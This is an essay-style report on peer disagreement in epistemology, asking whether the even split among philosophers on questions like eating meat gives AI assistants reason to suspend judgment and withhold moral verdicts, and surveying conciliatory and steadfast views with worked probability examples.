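# Peer disagreement as a reason for AI assistants to suspend moral judgment

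## The argument and the terms it uses

Peer disagreement is a topic in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge and justified belief. It concerns what you should believe when people as well placed as you to answer a question have answered it differently. The usual examples involve humans, such as two economists who disagree about whether interest rates will rise or fall, or two friends who disagree about what they ate at lunch last week. The problem also arises for AI assistants, which are general-purpose systems built on language models that answer users' questions, because people ask them about matters on which the best-informed humans disagree.

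Suppose a user asks an assistant whether it is wrong to eat meat. The user already knows the standard arguments and wants to hear which side is right. The assistant could say that eating meat is wrong, say that it is permissible, or lay out the considerations without picking a side. Philosophers split almost evenly on this question. Bourget and Chalmers put it to English-speaking philosophers around the world in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 48 percent leaned towards the view that eating meat is permissible in ordinary circumstances, 26 percent towards vegetarianism and 18 percent towards veganism (respondents could endorse more than one answer).

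One argument for declining to pick has four steps:

1. If those who are as well placed as you to answer a question are divided over it, you should suspend judgment on it.
2. Moral experts are divided on many moral questions.
3. The assistant is no better placed to answer those questions than the experts on either side.
4. One should not assert what one should suspend judgment on.

So on those questions the assistant should withhold its verdict.

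The first three steps lead to the conclusion that the assistant should suspend judgment on the question of meat. Step 4 extends that conclusion from what the assistant believes to what it says. The argument needs step 3 to connect the assistant to the experts, because step 1 is about people as well placed as you and step 2 is about experts. Without step 3, an assistant that was better at ethics than the philosophers could note their division and take a side anyway. Step 3 requires only that the assistant be "no better placed" than they are, because if it were worse at ethics than all of them, its opinion would count for even less against an even split.

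The term "divided" needs a threshold, since nearly every claim has some educated opponent. On the version of step 1 in Rowland's *The Epistemology of Moral Disagreement* (2017), you should suspend belief, other things equal, when opinion among your peers splits somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40 and everyone is about equally confident. Opinion on eating meat falls within that range if vegetarians and vegans count as one side. They should, since both think eating meat is wrong. About one philosopher in eight gave some other answer.

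### Belief and speech

The argument moves between states of mind and things said, so the terms for each have to stay apart.

A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Someone who thinks rain is as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain.

To *suspend judgment* on a claim is to consider it and neither believe nor disbelieve it. A juror who has followed the whole trial and still cannot say whether the defendant did it has suspended judgment. Sleeping through the trial would not count, because the juror would not have considered the case. McGrath makes the same point in *Being Neutral* with the example of rocks, which have no beliefs either way but are not agnostics. Suspending judgment also does not require a credence of exactly 0.5, since, as Friedman observes in *Suspended Judgment*, a person who suspends may favour one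 answer without having decided which is true. An assistant with a credence of 0.6 that eating meat is wrong could therefore still have suspended judgment, and if a user asked which way it leaned, it could answer.

*Withholding a verdict* means not saying which side of a moral question is right, whatever one believes. A teacher who is sure that eating meat is wrong but will not tell her class withholds her verdict without suspending judgment. McGrath notes that epistemologists commonly use "withholding", "agnosticism" and "suspension of judgment" as names for one neutral state of mind, but here "withholding" always refers to speech.

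The difference between suspending judgment and merely giving no answer is clear in machines. *Abstaining Machine Learning* (2024) compares suspended judgment with the behaviour of systems that sometimes give no answer, and describes a kind of abstention in which designers decide in advance that the algorithm should not settle a certain question. Such a system withholds a verdict without having weighed anything. An assistant whose developers had simply forbidden it to give moral opinions would also comply with the argument's conclusion, but steps 1 to 3 would have played no part in it.

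The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) gives the case of a doctor whose colleagues agree that surgery and medication are too close to call for her patient. She should suspend judgment on which treatment is best, but she cannot suspend treatment, because deliberating for days amounts to choosing against surgery. There are three options with a belief (believe, disbelieve or suspend) but only two with an action (do it or don't), and answering a user is an action. The doctor can operate without asserting that surgery is best, so her case is not a counterexample to step 4. But it shows that step 4 does not follow from the meaning of "suspend" and needs its own defence.

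The last two terms are kinds of evidence. *First-order evidence* bears directly on the question. For the question of eating meat, it includes what biologists know about pain in pigs, or an argument that animals have rights. *Higher-order evidence* is evidence about how well you reasoned, such as the discovery that a colleague as careful as you considered the same biology and the same arguments and reached the opposite conclusion. Her disagreement adds no new evidence about pigs, but it may give you reason to suspect a mistake in your own thinking, and step 1 depends on that suspicion having some force. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* notes that authors understand the term differently and that an uncontroversial definition is hard to find, but the rough definition above is enough here.

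All these terms were developed to describe people. A reader who doubts that a language model has beliefs can apply the first three steps of the argument to its developers instead, who do have beliefs and must decide what the system should say about meat.

### Who counts as a peer

Philosophers define "epistemic peer" in two ways, and the choice affects step 3 more than any other part of the argument.

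Kelly (2005), in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, counts two people as peers on a question if they are equally familiar with the relevant evidence and arguments and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. Kelly takes the term from Gary Gutting, a philosopher of religion who used it in 1982 to mean equality in such virtues alone.

The other definition depends only on the likelihood of being right. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, says that you count a friend as a peer about a claim when you think that, if the two of you turn out to disagree about it, you are equally likely to be mistaken. Elga defends this departure from ordinary usage by arguing that if you think your friend would more probably be the one mistaken, it would be odd to call her your peer on that question, however clever, honest and well informed you take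 her to be.

Rowland describes a case in which the two definitions give different results. A professional mathematician and an ordinary adult both have to work out 4 × 12. The mathematician has far more mathematical ability, so on the first definition she is the other's superior even here. But both are almost certain to say 48, so on the second definition they are peers. Rowland finds the second result more natural. That seems right, because if they did give different answers, her doctorate would hardly show which of them had made the mistake.

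In this report, an epistemic peer is someone you judge, setting the dispute aside, to be as likely as you to answer the disputed question correctly. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on disagreement gives the example of Janice and Danny, who have compared their mathematics homework for years. When their answers differed, each was right 40 percent of the time, and both were wrong the remaining 20 percent. If they differ over the next problem, and neither has had more time or less sleep, each has good reason to treat the other as a peer.

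The likelihood definition suits an argument about AI because the other definition, which requires equal evidence and ability, would end the discussion too early. Feldman and Warfield (2010), in their edited collection *Disagreement*, concede that exact equality rarely if ever holds even between two people, and they treat it as an idealization. It is not a useful idealization for a philosopher and a language model, because the model's training has covered more moral philosophy than anyone could read in a lifetime, yet the model has never been hungry or kept an animal. Under the likelihood definition, such differences matter only to the extent that they affect accuracy, and strengths in one area can make up for weaknesses in another. But somebody has to estimate that accuracy, and they can't do it by checking answers afterwards, as Danny and Janice could, because ethics has no answer key.

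The definition concerns whom you *judge* to be a peer, which can differ from who is one. Elga remarks that evidence can mislead, so it is sometimes reasonable to take a wise adviser for a fool. Step 3 therefore depends on what the assistant or its developers have reason to think about the assistant's standing.

The other detail is the phrase "apart from the disputed question". The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of someone who is very confident that global warming is happening and who regards an acquaintance, Taylor, as equally likely to judge the matter correctly, since Taylor knows the same facts about what scientists think. Asked who would be right if Taylor turned out to deny global warming, this person answers, "I would, with 95 percent probability." That figure relies on the person's confidence in the claim Taylor would be denying. If the person sets that claim aside, Taylor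 is a peer again. One of the main disagreements between defenders and critics of step 1 is whether rationality requires anyone to set it aside.

### From Sidgwick to the present debate

Kelly traces the thought behind step 1 to the ancient skeptic Sextus Empiricus, who reported an argument that undecided disputes, among philosophers and in ordinary life, drive us to suspend judgment. The classic modern statement, which is about ethics in particular, comes from Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics* (1907). Sidgwick holds that an apparently self-evident moral principle reaches the highest degree of certainty only if its terms are clear, it still seems self-evident after careful reflection, it is consistent with other such principles, and other people do not deny it. He reasons that truth is the same for everyone, so if my judgment conflicts with yours, one of us has made an error. If I have no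 more reason to suspect you than to suspect myself, comparing the two judgments "necessarily reduces me temporarily to a state of neutrality".

Sidgwick's claim is weaker than step 1. Kelly's quotation of the passage omits the word "temporarily" and stops before the next sentence, in which Sidgwick adds that the result is "not exactly suspense of judgment". He describes an alternation in which I affirm the principle when I attend to it and become neutral when I attend to my opponent. I have certainly lost scientific certitude, but a person can lose that and still believe a good deal. Sidgwick also ends the chapter by allowing that common-sense morality, for all its failures as a science, may be perfectly adequate to guide ordinary people in ordinary circumstances. A user deciding what to have for dinner is in ordinary circumstances, but Sidgwick was thinking of conduct on which educated people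 roughly agree, and philosophers today do not roughly agree about eating meat. The passage gives some support to step 1 but rather little to the conclusion.

For most of the following century, few philosophers pursued the point. Moral philosophers who wrote about disagreement mainly asked whether it shows that there are no moral facts. Step 1 instead assumes that there is a right answer and concerns how confident you may be that you have found it. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that people cannot disagree if they start from the same prior probabilities, update them by the standard rule of probability theory and have common knowledge of one another's opinions. Kelly objects that the first assumption is too strong, because people who share prior probabilities already agree on what any piece of evidence would show, and two peers may not.

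Philosophers used to discuss the question mostly in the philosophy of religion, where Gutting and others asked whether the variety of faiths should trouble believers. In 1996 Peter van Inwagen argued that almost everyone is in the believer's position about something. The debate grew quickly in the 2000s. Kelly argued for keeping one's view when peers disagree, Elga argued against it, and in 2009 Christensen's *Disagreement as Evidence* arranged the replies along a spectrum from "conciliatory" to "steadfast". More recent work often treats peer disagreement as one instance of a larger problem. *More Hope for Conciliationism*, for example, argues that the conciliatory view probably follows if higher-order evidence should affect our beliefs about the world at all, and that it is still unsettled whether it should.

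*Conciliationism* is the family of views holding that you should become less confident when you learn that a peer disagrees with you. Its strongest common form is the equal weight view, which holds that you should give a peer's conclusion as much weight as your own.

A *steadfast view* is any view on which you may sometimes keep your full confidence even when a peer disagrees. According to Feldman and Warfield, nobody defends the stronger position that you can always safely ignore peers.

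Step 1 is a demanding conciliationist claim, since it calls for suspending judgment where a milder conciliationist might only lower their credence somewhat. The discussion of this step is the longest and covers how the rule changes confidence, what supports holding firm against equals, whether conciliationism undermines itself, and whether a rule that looks right for arithmetic also applies to moral questions. Step 2 depends on what a divided profession is evidence of. Step 3 depends on whether an AI is anyone's epistemic peer, and experiments on how language models respond when users contradict them are also relevant. Step 4, the move from suspending belief to withholding a verdict, comes last, together with the rules that AI companies have written for their own assistants.

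## How the conciliatory rule changes confidence

Conciliationists often begin with a case from Christensen's *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007). Five friends at dinner agree to add a 20 percent tip and split the cost evenly. You do the sum in your head and become highly confident that each share is $43. One of your friends also works it out in her head and becomes just as confident that each share is $45.

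Christensen sets up the case so that nothing favours either of you. You have split many bills this way and usually agree, and when you have disagreed, she has been right as often as you. Neither of you is especially tired or has drunk more wine than the other, and neither felt more or less sure of the sum than usual. Christensen concludes that you should now regard $43 and $45 as about equally likely. Few philosophers object to that verdict. Gausselin notes in *Conciliationism and the Peer-Undermining Problem* that even Kelly, a prominent critic of conciliationism, grants that clear cases make the view seem compelling.

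The drop in confidence can be very large. Suppose each of you gets 99 bills in 100 right and your mistakes are independent. You will then disagree on about 2 bills in 100, and in roughly half of those the mistake will be yours. So your confidence in $43 should fall from 99 percent to about 50, or slightly less because you will occasionally both be wrong. An excellent record doesn't prevent this drop, because your rare mistakes usually show up as disagreements.

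Christensen compares the diners to two watches of the same make and age, one reading 4:10 and the other 4:20. Wearing one of them is no reason to trust it more. A critic may reply that you, unlike a watch, have to judge from inside your own reasoning, which still seems correct to you. Christensen answers with two weather forecasters who have equal records and the same data. Before they start work, each would say that if they disagree, both are equally likely to have made the mistake. Each also knows in advance that her own reasoning will seem convincing to her, so she should not change her estimate when it does.

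### Elga's rule

Elga gives the equal weight view an exact form. When you learn that an adviser disagrees with you, your new confidence that you are right should match the prior probability you gave to being right if such a disagreement arose:

new P(I am right) = prior P(I am right, given a disagreement in these circumstances)

The right-hand side is a conditional probability, the probability of one thing supposing another is true. If you thought beforehand that in a disagreement you would be right half the time, you should be 50 percent confident that you are right once the disagreement happens. But suppose you know that your friend can't think straight in the heat, and you are 80 percent sure beforehand that she would be wrong in a hot-weather disagreement. If you then disagree on a hot day, you should be 80 percent sure that she is wrong.

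Elga uses "prior" to mean what you think with certain considerations set aside, not what you thought earlier. You may have made up your mind about eating meat years before you met the friend who now disagrees, when you had no opinion of her at all. But you can still set aside your reasoning about eating meat, and what you know of hers, and ask which of you would probably be right. Similarly, if your view of Jennifer Lopez comes partly from meeting her and partly from the tabloids, you can say what you think of her apart from the tabloids.

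For a disagreement over multiplication, Elga would count as "circumstances" how much scratch paper and coffee each of you had, how confident each of you felt, and whether the problem involves carrying many 1s (if your friend tends to forget them). Elga excludes the detailed chain of reasoning that led to your answer, because judging those steps means working through the disputed problem again. Without some such limit, the rule would be trivial, because it would only require you to update on everything you have learned, which steadfast philosophers can accept too.

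Another restaurant bill shows why the circumstances of a disagreement matter. After a modest dinner, you work out that your share is $28, but your friend says it is $280. Elga argues that the rule doesn't require you to treat the two answers as equally likely, which would be odd, because the circumstances include the fact that your friend's answer strikes you as insane. Before doing the sum, you would have expected to be right in most disagreements of that sort, so you may stay confident. But if your friend finds $28 just as insane, and each of you has had to back down in about half of past disagreements like this, the rule again sets your confidence at 50 percent.

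Pasnau (2014), in *Veiled Disagreement*, objects that Elga's limit leaves out too much. In his example, Anna and Tommy give different answers to a word problem on a mathematics test. Anna set up an equation and solved it, while Tommy chose answer *c*, as he does for every word problem. Once Anna learns this, she should stop treating him as a peer, yet his method is part of the reasoning that Elga tells her to ignore. Pasnau instead borrows the veil of ignorance from the political philosopher John Rawls. You consider everything about the dispute, including both lines of reasoning, but as if you did not know which party you were or where you stood on anything the two of you contest. Anna can still prefer her method behind the veil, because Tommy would readily admit that it is better.

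Pasnau's version and Elga's should usually give the same result in a dispute over eating meat. When two philosophers disagree about animal rights, one will seldom concede that the other has the better method, so each would have to set aside her preference for her own method.

### The horse races

Elga's main argument for the rule is that rejecting it leads to an absurd result. You and a friend watch a race between two horses, A and B, and beforehand you consider her as good a judge of races as you are. You become confident that A won, and she becomes equally confident that B did. If you could reasonably remain 70 percent confident that you were right, you would have some evidence that you are the better judge, since you would probably have been right about this race and she would have been wrong.

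If the two of you disagree in this way about 100 races, and nobody tells either of you who won, you should expect to have been right about 70 of them. If the races are independent, you should be more than 99.99 percent sure that you were right more often than she was. You would have become almost certain that you are the better judge merely by comparing your answers with hers and favoring your own. Elga calls this absurd, even if you really are the better judge, because the comparison gives you no evidence that you are.

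Philosophers call this kind of reasoning *bootstrapping*. It is like testing your colour vision by looking at a red wall, seeing red, and counting that as a correct result. If you instead gave your own verdicts less than half the weight, you could become certain that your friend was the better judge, again without finding out who won any of the races.

Comparing answers can sometimes teach you who is more reliable, and the argument doesn't rule this out. Kelly raises the case of a stranger who disagrees with you about one thing after another, until it seems natural to lose faith in the stranger. Christensen's later paper, *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism*, accepts that response and explains it with an example about almanacs. You know that your almanac is from a good publisher and 98 percent accurate. Of other people's almanacs, 99 in 100 are equally good, and 1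 in 100 is right only 1 percent of the time. On true-or-false questions with independent errors, a single conflict with a stranger's almanac should lower your confidence in your own from 98 percent to about 60 percent. But if the two conflict on all of 17 questions, your confidence should rise above 98 percent. Two good almanacs would almost never conflict so often, so the stranger's is almost certainly a bad one.

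This is legitimate because you had special information about your own almanac before any conflict arose. In Elga's races you have no comparable information, since you began by regarding your friend as an equally good judge.

### Independence

The bootstrapper's mistake is using disputed verdicts to judge the reliability of the person who disputes them. Christensen states a general principle against this, called *Independence*. Under this principle, when you assess how far to trust someone's opinion on a question in order to decide whether to change your own, you may not rely on the reasoning behind your initial opinion.

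Independence is meant to stop you from reasoning, "She is usually reliable, but the answer is $43, so this time she is wrong, and I can ignore her." The same reasoning could be used to dismiss anyone. Christensen imagines an ordinary diner who gets $43 while 17 expert mental calculators all get $45. The diner could dismiss all 17 this way, which would be grossly irrational even if $43 happened to be correct. Conciliationists need Independence because without it, your working for $43 would count as evidence that your friend had made a mistake, and you would no longer regard her as a peer once she disagreed.

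Disagreement is only one way of learning that you may have made a mistake. In another of Christensen's cases, a doctor works out a patient's dose and then learns that she had earlier been given a drug that causes 99 percent of people to make errors in such tasks. She must ask someone to check the dose, even if she is in the other 1 percent and got it right, because she can't use the suspect reasoning to show that the same reasoning is sound.

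Independence still allows you to use facts *about* your reasoning. Suppose your friend says that each share of the dinner for five is $450, which is more than the whole bill. You may dismiss her answer, just as you would have rejected $450 if your own arithmetic had produced it. Christensen thinks the right explanation is that you have checked your belief with a common-sense test, which is much less prone to error than mental arithmetic, and have no reason to think she did the same, not that "it can't be $450."

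In a harder case, you work out the bill on paper, check it, and then redo it several times on a calculator, getting $43 every time. Your friend appears to have taken just as much care and reports $45. Many people feel that you should barely lower your confidence, and some critics take this to refute Independence, since your only reason to suspect her seems to be that you are sure of $43. Christensen agrees that you may remain confident, but for a different reason. Two people who had both checked so carefully would almost never sincerely report different answers, so something strange has probably happened. Perhaps one of you is joking, lying or on drugs, and you can rule these out for yourself much better than for her.

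That reasoning doesn't rely on the $43 figure, and you could have written it down before the bill arrived. It would help little in the original restaurant case, where an ordinary slip in mental arithmetic is by far the most likely explanation and you can't rule out that you made one.

High confidence doesn't exempt you from the conciliatory rule unless it reflects a reliable method that your opponent probably didn't use. Christensen's example is a lottery with a million tickets, each printed with three numbers whose sum is the ticket's entry in the draw. You are almost certain that your friend's ticket has lost, and when you add up its numbers, the total isn't the winning number. Then she adds them up and says that it is. If she isn't joking, your confidence should drop sharply, because she is no more likely than you to have added wrongly. A philosopher who is certain that eating meat is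 wrong is in a similar position if she became certain through reading and reflection, the same method her opponents used.

Brauer, in *Disagreement, the Independence Thesis, and the Value of Repeated Reasoning*, points out that the phrase "the reasoning behind your initial belief" in Independence could mean the particular reasoning you went through or the general type. If it means only the particular reasoning, you might do the sum again and count the second result in your favour.

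### Changing your mind without suspending judgment

Under the simplest conciliatory rule, two peers average their credences. If you are at 0.9 and your peer is at 0.1, you both move to 0.5 and would naturally suspend judgment. If your peer is at 0.5 instead, you move to 0.7 and still think the claim is more likely true than false.

You may even keep a belief that your peer rejects. Christensen thinks this can happen when you are very confident and your peer is only just confident enough to disbelieve. Suppose, for simplicity, that believing a claim requires a credence of at least 0.6. Your credence is 0.95 and your peer's is 0.4, which is just low enough to count as disbelief. The average is 0.675, so you still believe the claim. Only a narrow range of credences allows this, however. If belief requires a credence above two-thirds, averaging a believer's credence with a disbeliever's never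 produces a belief.

Averaging also has faults as a general rule. Its result depends on the order in which you meet people, as Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) point out in *Updating on the Credences of Others*. If you start at 0.9 and meet someone at 0.5 and then someone at 0.1, you end at 0.4, but if you meet them in the opposite order, you end at 0.5. *What the "Equal Weight View" is* (2019) cites an older proof that, except in trivial cases, an agent who routinely splits the difference with peers will have credences that don't fit together over time.

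Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying instead. If your credence is *p* and your peer's is *q*, both of you should move to

pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

Suppose you and a peer both start at even odds, then each find separate evidence that raises your credence to 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. Combining the evidence multiplies the odds, giving 16 to 1, or a credence of about 0.94. Easwaran and colleagues call this mutual reinforcement "synergy". Averaging would leave you both at 0.8, as if the other person's evidence were worth nothing. The table compares the two rules. Its pair 0.8 and 0.4 comes from *Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025).

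| Your credence | Your peer's credence | Averaging | Multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.94 |

Both rules give 0.5 when the credences are equally far from 0.5 on opposite sides. They differ when a peer's credence is 0.5. When you multiply, her credence doesn't change yours, because she started at even odds and found nothing to move her.

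Which rule is better depends on whether people are relying on shared or private information (Dietrich and List 2014, *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*). If you and your peer both reached 0.8 by reading the same report, multiplying would count the report twice, but her agreement is still some evidence that you didn't make a mistake. Christensen describes someone who would have been nearly certain of a claim but settles on 0.92 because she knows she makes mistakes. She then learns that a peer, who probably made a similar allowance, is at 0.91. Averaging would lower her credence slightly, but it should rise, because the peer's agreement is some evidence that she didn't make a mistake. Moral philosophers mostly read the same arguments, so two who agree at 0.8 shouldn't move to 0.94, though each has some reason to become more confident.

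Elga denies that the equal weight view is a rule of averaging. You might regard a friend as your peer about arithmetic but as less than your peer about euthanasia, and averaging all your credences with hers uniformly would ignore that difference. Under Elga's more general formula, which covers agreement as well as disagreement, your credence in a claim should equal your prior credence in it, conditional on how you and your adviser have each evaluated it.

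Suppose two judges answer true-or-false questions. Each is right 80 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and they start from even odds. They will agree on 68 questions in 100, and on those each should be about 94 percent confident. On the other 32, each should be at 50 percent. They now know which answers to doubt, though their average confidence is still 80 percent, as it was before they compared answers.

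### Better and worse judges

The same calculation applies to people who are not peers. Suppose you are right 80 percent of the time. If someone who is right 90 percent of the time disagrees with you, your confidence in your answer should fall to about 31 percent. If she is right only 70 percent of the time, it should fall to about 63 percent. You can still favour your own answer over that of someone less reliable, but with less confidence than before.

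Christensen uses a medical case to argue that giving a peer's opinion equal weight means moving to the midpoint between your credence and theirs. You are a doctor with a credence of 0.65 in diagnosis A and 0.35 in diagnosis B. Your colleague's figures are the reverse, and you know from long experience that she is slightly more reliable than you. You should treat the patient for B, as the patient would surely want, even though your own reasoning still favours A. If you should move past the midpoint when your colleague is slightly more reliable, it is hard to see why you shouldn't move to the midpoint when the two of you are equally reliable.

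Under the conciliatory rule, if an assistant disagrees with a single moral philosopher and is no better placed than she is to judge the question, its confidence should end up at 0.5 or closer to her view than to its own. But the argument in this report concerns a divided profession, in which some experts agree with the assistant.

An even split among other people doesn't by itself give a third party reason to move to the middle. Christensen considers two peers who have studied the same evidence and reached credences of 0.2 and 0.8 in some claim. A third peer, who correctly takes the evidence to support 0.2, hears both opinions. Christensen thinks she should end up below 0.5, because one opinion supports her own while the other counts against it. If all three are equally reliable and make independent errors, the two opposed opinions cancel out and she can stay at 0.2.

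The argument can still support suspension on grounds of reliability. If a large group of experts divides evenly on a yes-or-no question, about half of them are wrong, so the group has done no better than a coin toss. An assistant that is no better placed than the experts can't expect to do better either, so its own leaning gives it little reason to favour a side. The strength of this evidence depends partly on whether the experts reached their views independently. If step 3 were false, and the assistant had good reason to think itself 80 percent accurate on such questions, it could keep its confidence at about 0.8.

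### When the rule requires suspension

According to Pasnau, giving equal weight to your peers requires you to suspend belief only under certain conditions. The two sides must be equal in number and have equal and opposite confidence, and everyone must have the same information and be equally reliable. If one of these conditions fails badly, the rule can require something other than suspending belief.

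Suppose you and two peers are each right 80 percent of the time. If both peers independently reach the answer opposite to yours, your confidence in your own should fall to 20 percent, so you should now believe that they are right. Differences in confidence can also change the result. Suppose philosophers were evenly divided over meat, but those who think that eating it is wrong had a credence of 0.9 in that claim and the others had 0.4. Averaging would give 0.65, and a survey that records only which side each philosopher takes can't rule out such a difference in confidence.

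Equal reliability looks like the hardest condition to meet, since no two people are equally good at anything. Pasnau replies that the condition concerns *expected* reliability, given what you know. You meet it if you have no good reason to think yourself more or less reliable than your opponent, even if you can't establish that you are exactly equal. People are often in that position.

But the comparison should concern questions as close as possible to the disputed one. Someone who is right about 98 percent of word problems and 60 percent of graph problems shouldn't use her overall average when the dispute is over a graph. By the same reasoning, an assistant's record in mathematics or law says little about its standing on meat, and even a general record in ethics would be a rough guide. (Elga adds that political opponents often don't regard each other as peers about abortion at all, because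 they disagree about so many connected questions.)

Pasnau and Christensen also differ over what to do when you can't tell how reliable someone is. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded and that Elvis told him so from a waffle. The man disputes almost everything you could use to show that you reason better than he does. If you had to move towards his view whenever you lacked independent grounds for trusting yourself more, you would have to give up most of what you believe. Christensen therefore favours moving towards someone's view only to the extent that you have good independent reason to think they are about as well informed and as likely to have reasoned correctly as you are.

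Step 3 is the claim that the assistant is "no better placed" than the experts. If its developers have no idea how accurate it is on moral questions, that ignorance may be enough on Pasnau's account to make the experts its peers. On Christensen's account, the developers would instead need positive evidence that the philosophers on either side are about as likely as the assistant to be right about meat.

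## Reasons for holding firm against equals

The conciliatory rule requires you to set aside your own reasoning about a question while you decide how far to trust an opponent. Critics reply that this reasoning may be the best guide you have. If an assistant has weighed the arguments about eating meat correctly and half the philosophers haven't, it seems strange that the quality of its reasoning should make no difference to what it ought to believe. The critics disagree about when you may hold firm, and some of their answers would give an assistant much more freedom to do so than others.

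### Judging the evidence correctly

In 2005 Kelly defended what philosophers now call the right-reasons view. On this view, if two people have the same evidence and only one of them judges it correctly, that person may keep her belief and the other has to change. Croce argues in *The Epistemology of Disagreement* that once the two have compared notes, each has the original evidence plus two opposing opinions about what it supports, her own and her peer's. The opinions have equal weight, so they cancel out and leave the original evidence, which supports whatever it supported before.

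Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015), reaches the same verdict by arguing that any mistake about what rationality requires is a failure of rationality. This is surprising because people can be rational and still hold false beliefs about most other things. For example, a detective misled by planted fingerprints may suspect the wrong person without having reasoned badly.

Titelbaum starts from the common view that akrasia, having an attitude while believing that you ought not to have it, is irrational. In the simplest case, suppose your situation requires you to believe that a defendant is guilty, but also permits you to think that this belief is irrational. Since you must believe he is guilty, also thinking that belief irrational would make you akratic. So your situation can't permit you to think it irrational.

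A conciliationist can answer that a peer's dissent changes your situation and therefore what you are required to believe. Titelbaum therefore needs the general thesis, which implies that you still make a rational mistake if the dissent leads you to misjudge what the original evidence required.

Kelly has since given up the right-reasons view. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), he imagines a mathematician who proves a famous conjecture alone. She shows the proof to her colleagues one at a time, and each studies it carefully and declares it unsound, until the whole profession agrees that it fails. The proof is correct, but she would be unreasonable to remain practically certain of it. Even the first colleague's verdict should lower her confidence a little. Otherwise she could reasonably remain just as confident after the second verdict, the third, and so on.

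Titelbaum has two ways to soften this result. First, the thesis is meant for identifying rational flaws in states of mind, not for giving advice, so it may be compatible with telling the mathematician to be cautious. Second, Titelbaum's arguments allow for limiting rational requirements to what is sufficiently obvious or accessible to the person. That limit might exempt a difficult proof, but it would probably also exempt the arguments about meat.

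Field's *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) shows what is at stake in accepting or rejecting the thesis. The requirements of rationality are inconsistent if they apply to everyone, people can make rational mistakes about them, and people must also follow their own judgments about them. Titelbaum avoids the inconsistency by denying that such mistakes can be rational. Field argues that they can be, and so has to look for another source of the inconsistency.

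On the right-reasons view, an assistant may take a side on whether eating meat is wrong if it has judged the arguments correctly. This condition is of little use to the assistant's developers. Philosophers on both sides think they have judged the arguments correctly, and about half of them are wrong, so a developer can't write a policy that limits the assistant to correct verdicts.

### Counting all the evidence

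Kelly's later position, the total evidence view, lies between the right-reasons view and the equal weight view. Kelly introduces it with an example in which two peers have studied the same substantial body of evidence about a hypothesis. One has a credence of 0.8 in the hypothesis and the other 0.2. Under the equal weight view, both should move to 0.5.

Kelly points out that this description leaves out what the evidence supports. Suppose it supports a credence of only 0.2, and the second peer holds that credence because they assessed the evidence correctly. The first peer, at 0.8, has badly overestimated it. Before they meet, only the first peer needs to change their credence. After they meet, the equal weight view requires each to move by 0.3, as if they had assessed the evidence equally well. It would require the same if the evidence had supported 0.8 or any other credence, so the evidence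 they studied no longer affects what the view tells them to believe.

By Kelly's reasoning, both should end up between 0.2 and 0.5, though Kelly gives no formula for the exact figure. If it were 0.35, the careful peer would move up by 0.15 from 0.2, and the careless one would move down by 0.45 from 0.8. They would reach the same figure because they now have the same evidence, including the fact that they disagreed.

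Kelly gives two explanations of why the careful peer should adjust her view at all. The better one is that nobody can be certain of having judged the evidence correctly, even when she has, and a peer's dissent is a reason to doubt it. The weaker one is that adding two opposed opinions leaves a larger share of the total evidence favouring agnosticism, but two independent, equally strong pieces of evidence pointing in opposite directions normally leave the odds unchanged.

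In a second case, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one peer is at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. Averaging takes both to 0.8. If that makes 0.8 reasonable, two people who misread the evidence have become rational just by meeting each other. A conciliationist might reply that a reasonable belief requires both splitting the difference and having read the evidence correctly. Kelly answers that the two peers in the first case would then both end at 0.5 on exactly the same evidence, yet only one of those credences would be reasonable.

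*A Defense of the (Almost) Equal Weight View* accepts that you should believe what your total evidence supports, and argues that giving a peer's view equal weight is a way to do that. It defends equal weight fully for the peer whose original credence was correct, but only tentatively for the one whose credence was wrong. This directly challenges Kelly, whose argument is meant to protect the peer who was right.

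The main objection to the total evidence view is that the careful peer can't tell that she is the careful one. Kelly replies that a person who recognizes what her evidence supports has better justification for trusting her reading than a person who only seems to recognize it, even if the two experiences feel the same. This may be right about justification, but it doesn't help the peers settle their dispute, since each will claim to be the one who recognized what the evidence supports, and Kelly grants that nothing alerts a person who gets the evidence wrong.

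The total evidence view escapes Elga's argument about the horse races. That argument works against anyone who favours their own verdicts by a fixed margin, which Kelly agrees is absurd. Kelly's view sets no fixed margin, and in some disagreements the evidence will favour your friend. The view also lets you stop regarding someone as a peer after a run of disagreements, provided their arguments really were flimsy and you weren't too dogmatic to see their merits.

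When a profession is divided, the total evidence view may lead an assistant to much the same conclusion as the equal weight view. Kelly holds that as more peers give their opinions, those opinions count for more and the original evidence for less. If an unlimited number of peers split evenly, they should all suspend judgment, whatever the original evidence supported.

But this assumes that the peers reached their views independently. Kelly cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation trained at Oxford mostly accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths (roughly, between truths of meaning and truths about the world), while those trained at Harvard mostly rejected it. A student who believes something because her teacher does adds no evidence beyond the teacher's opinion. If moral philosophers got their views on meat from their teachers,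 the arguments would count for more, and the assistant would have to assess them.

### Trusting yourself

On both of Kelly's views, it makes no difference that one of the two opinions is yours. Croce describes other philosophers, including David Enoch and Ralph Wedgwood, who think it does. They hold that you may favour your own judgment because rational thought depends on trusting your own faculties, and Wedgwood's version permits an "egocentric bias".

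*More Hope for Conciliationism* reports Enoch's argument that you can't treat yourself as one measuring instrument among others. Any inquiry has to start from what you already believe, so where an onlooker sees two people with opposite beliefs, you see a fact and someone who denies it. You may therefore count the disagreement as a mistake on your peer's part. Enoch still thinks you should become less confident in the disputed claim and in the reliability of both of you, but your estimate of your peer's reliability should fall further.

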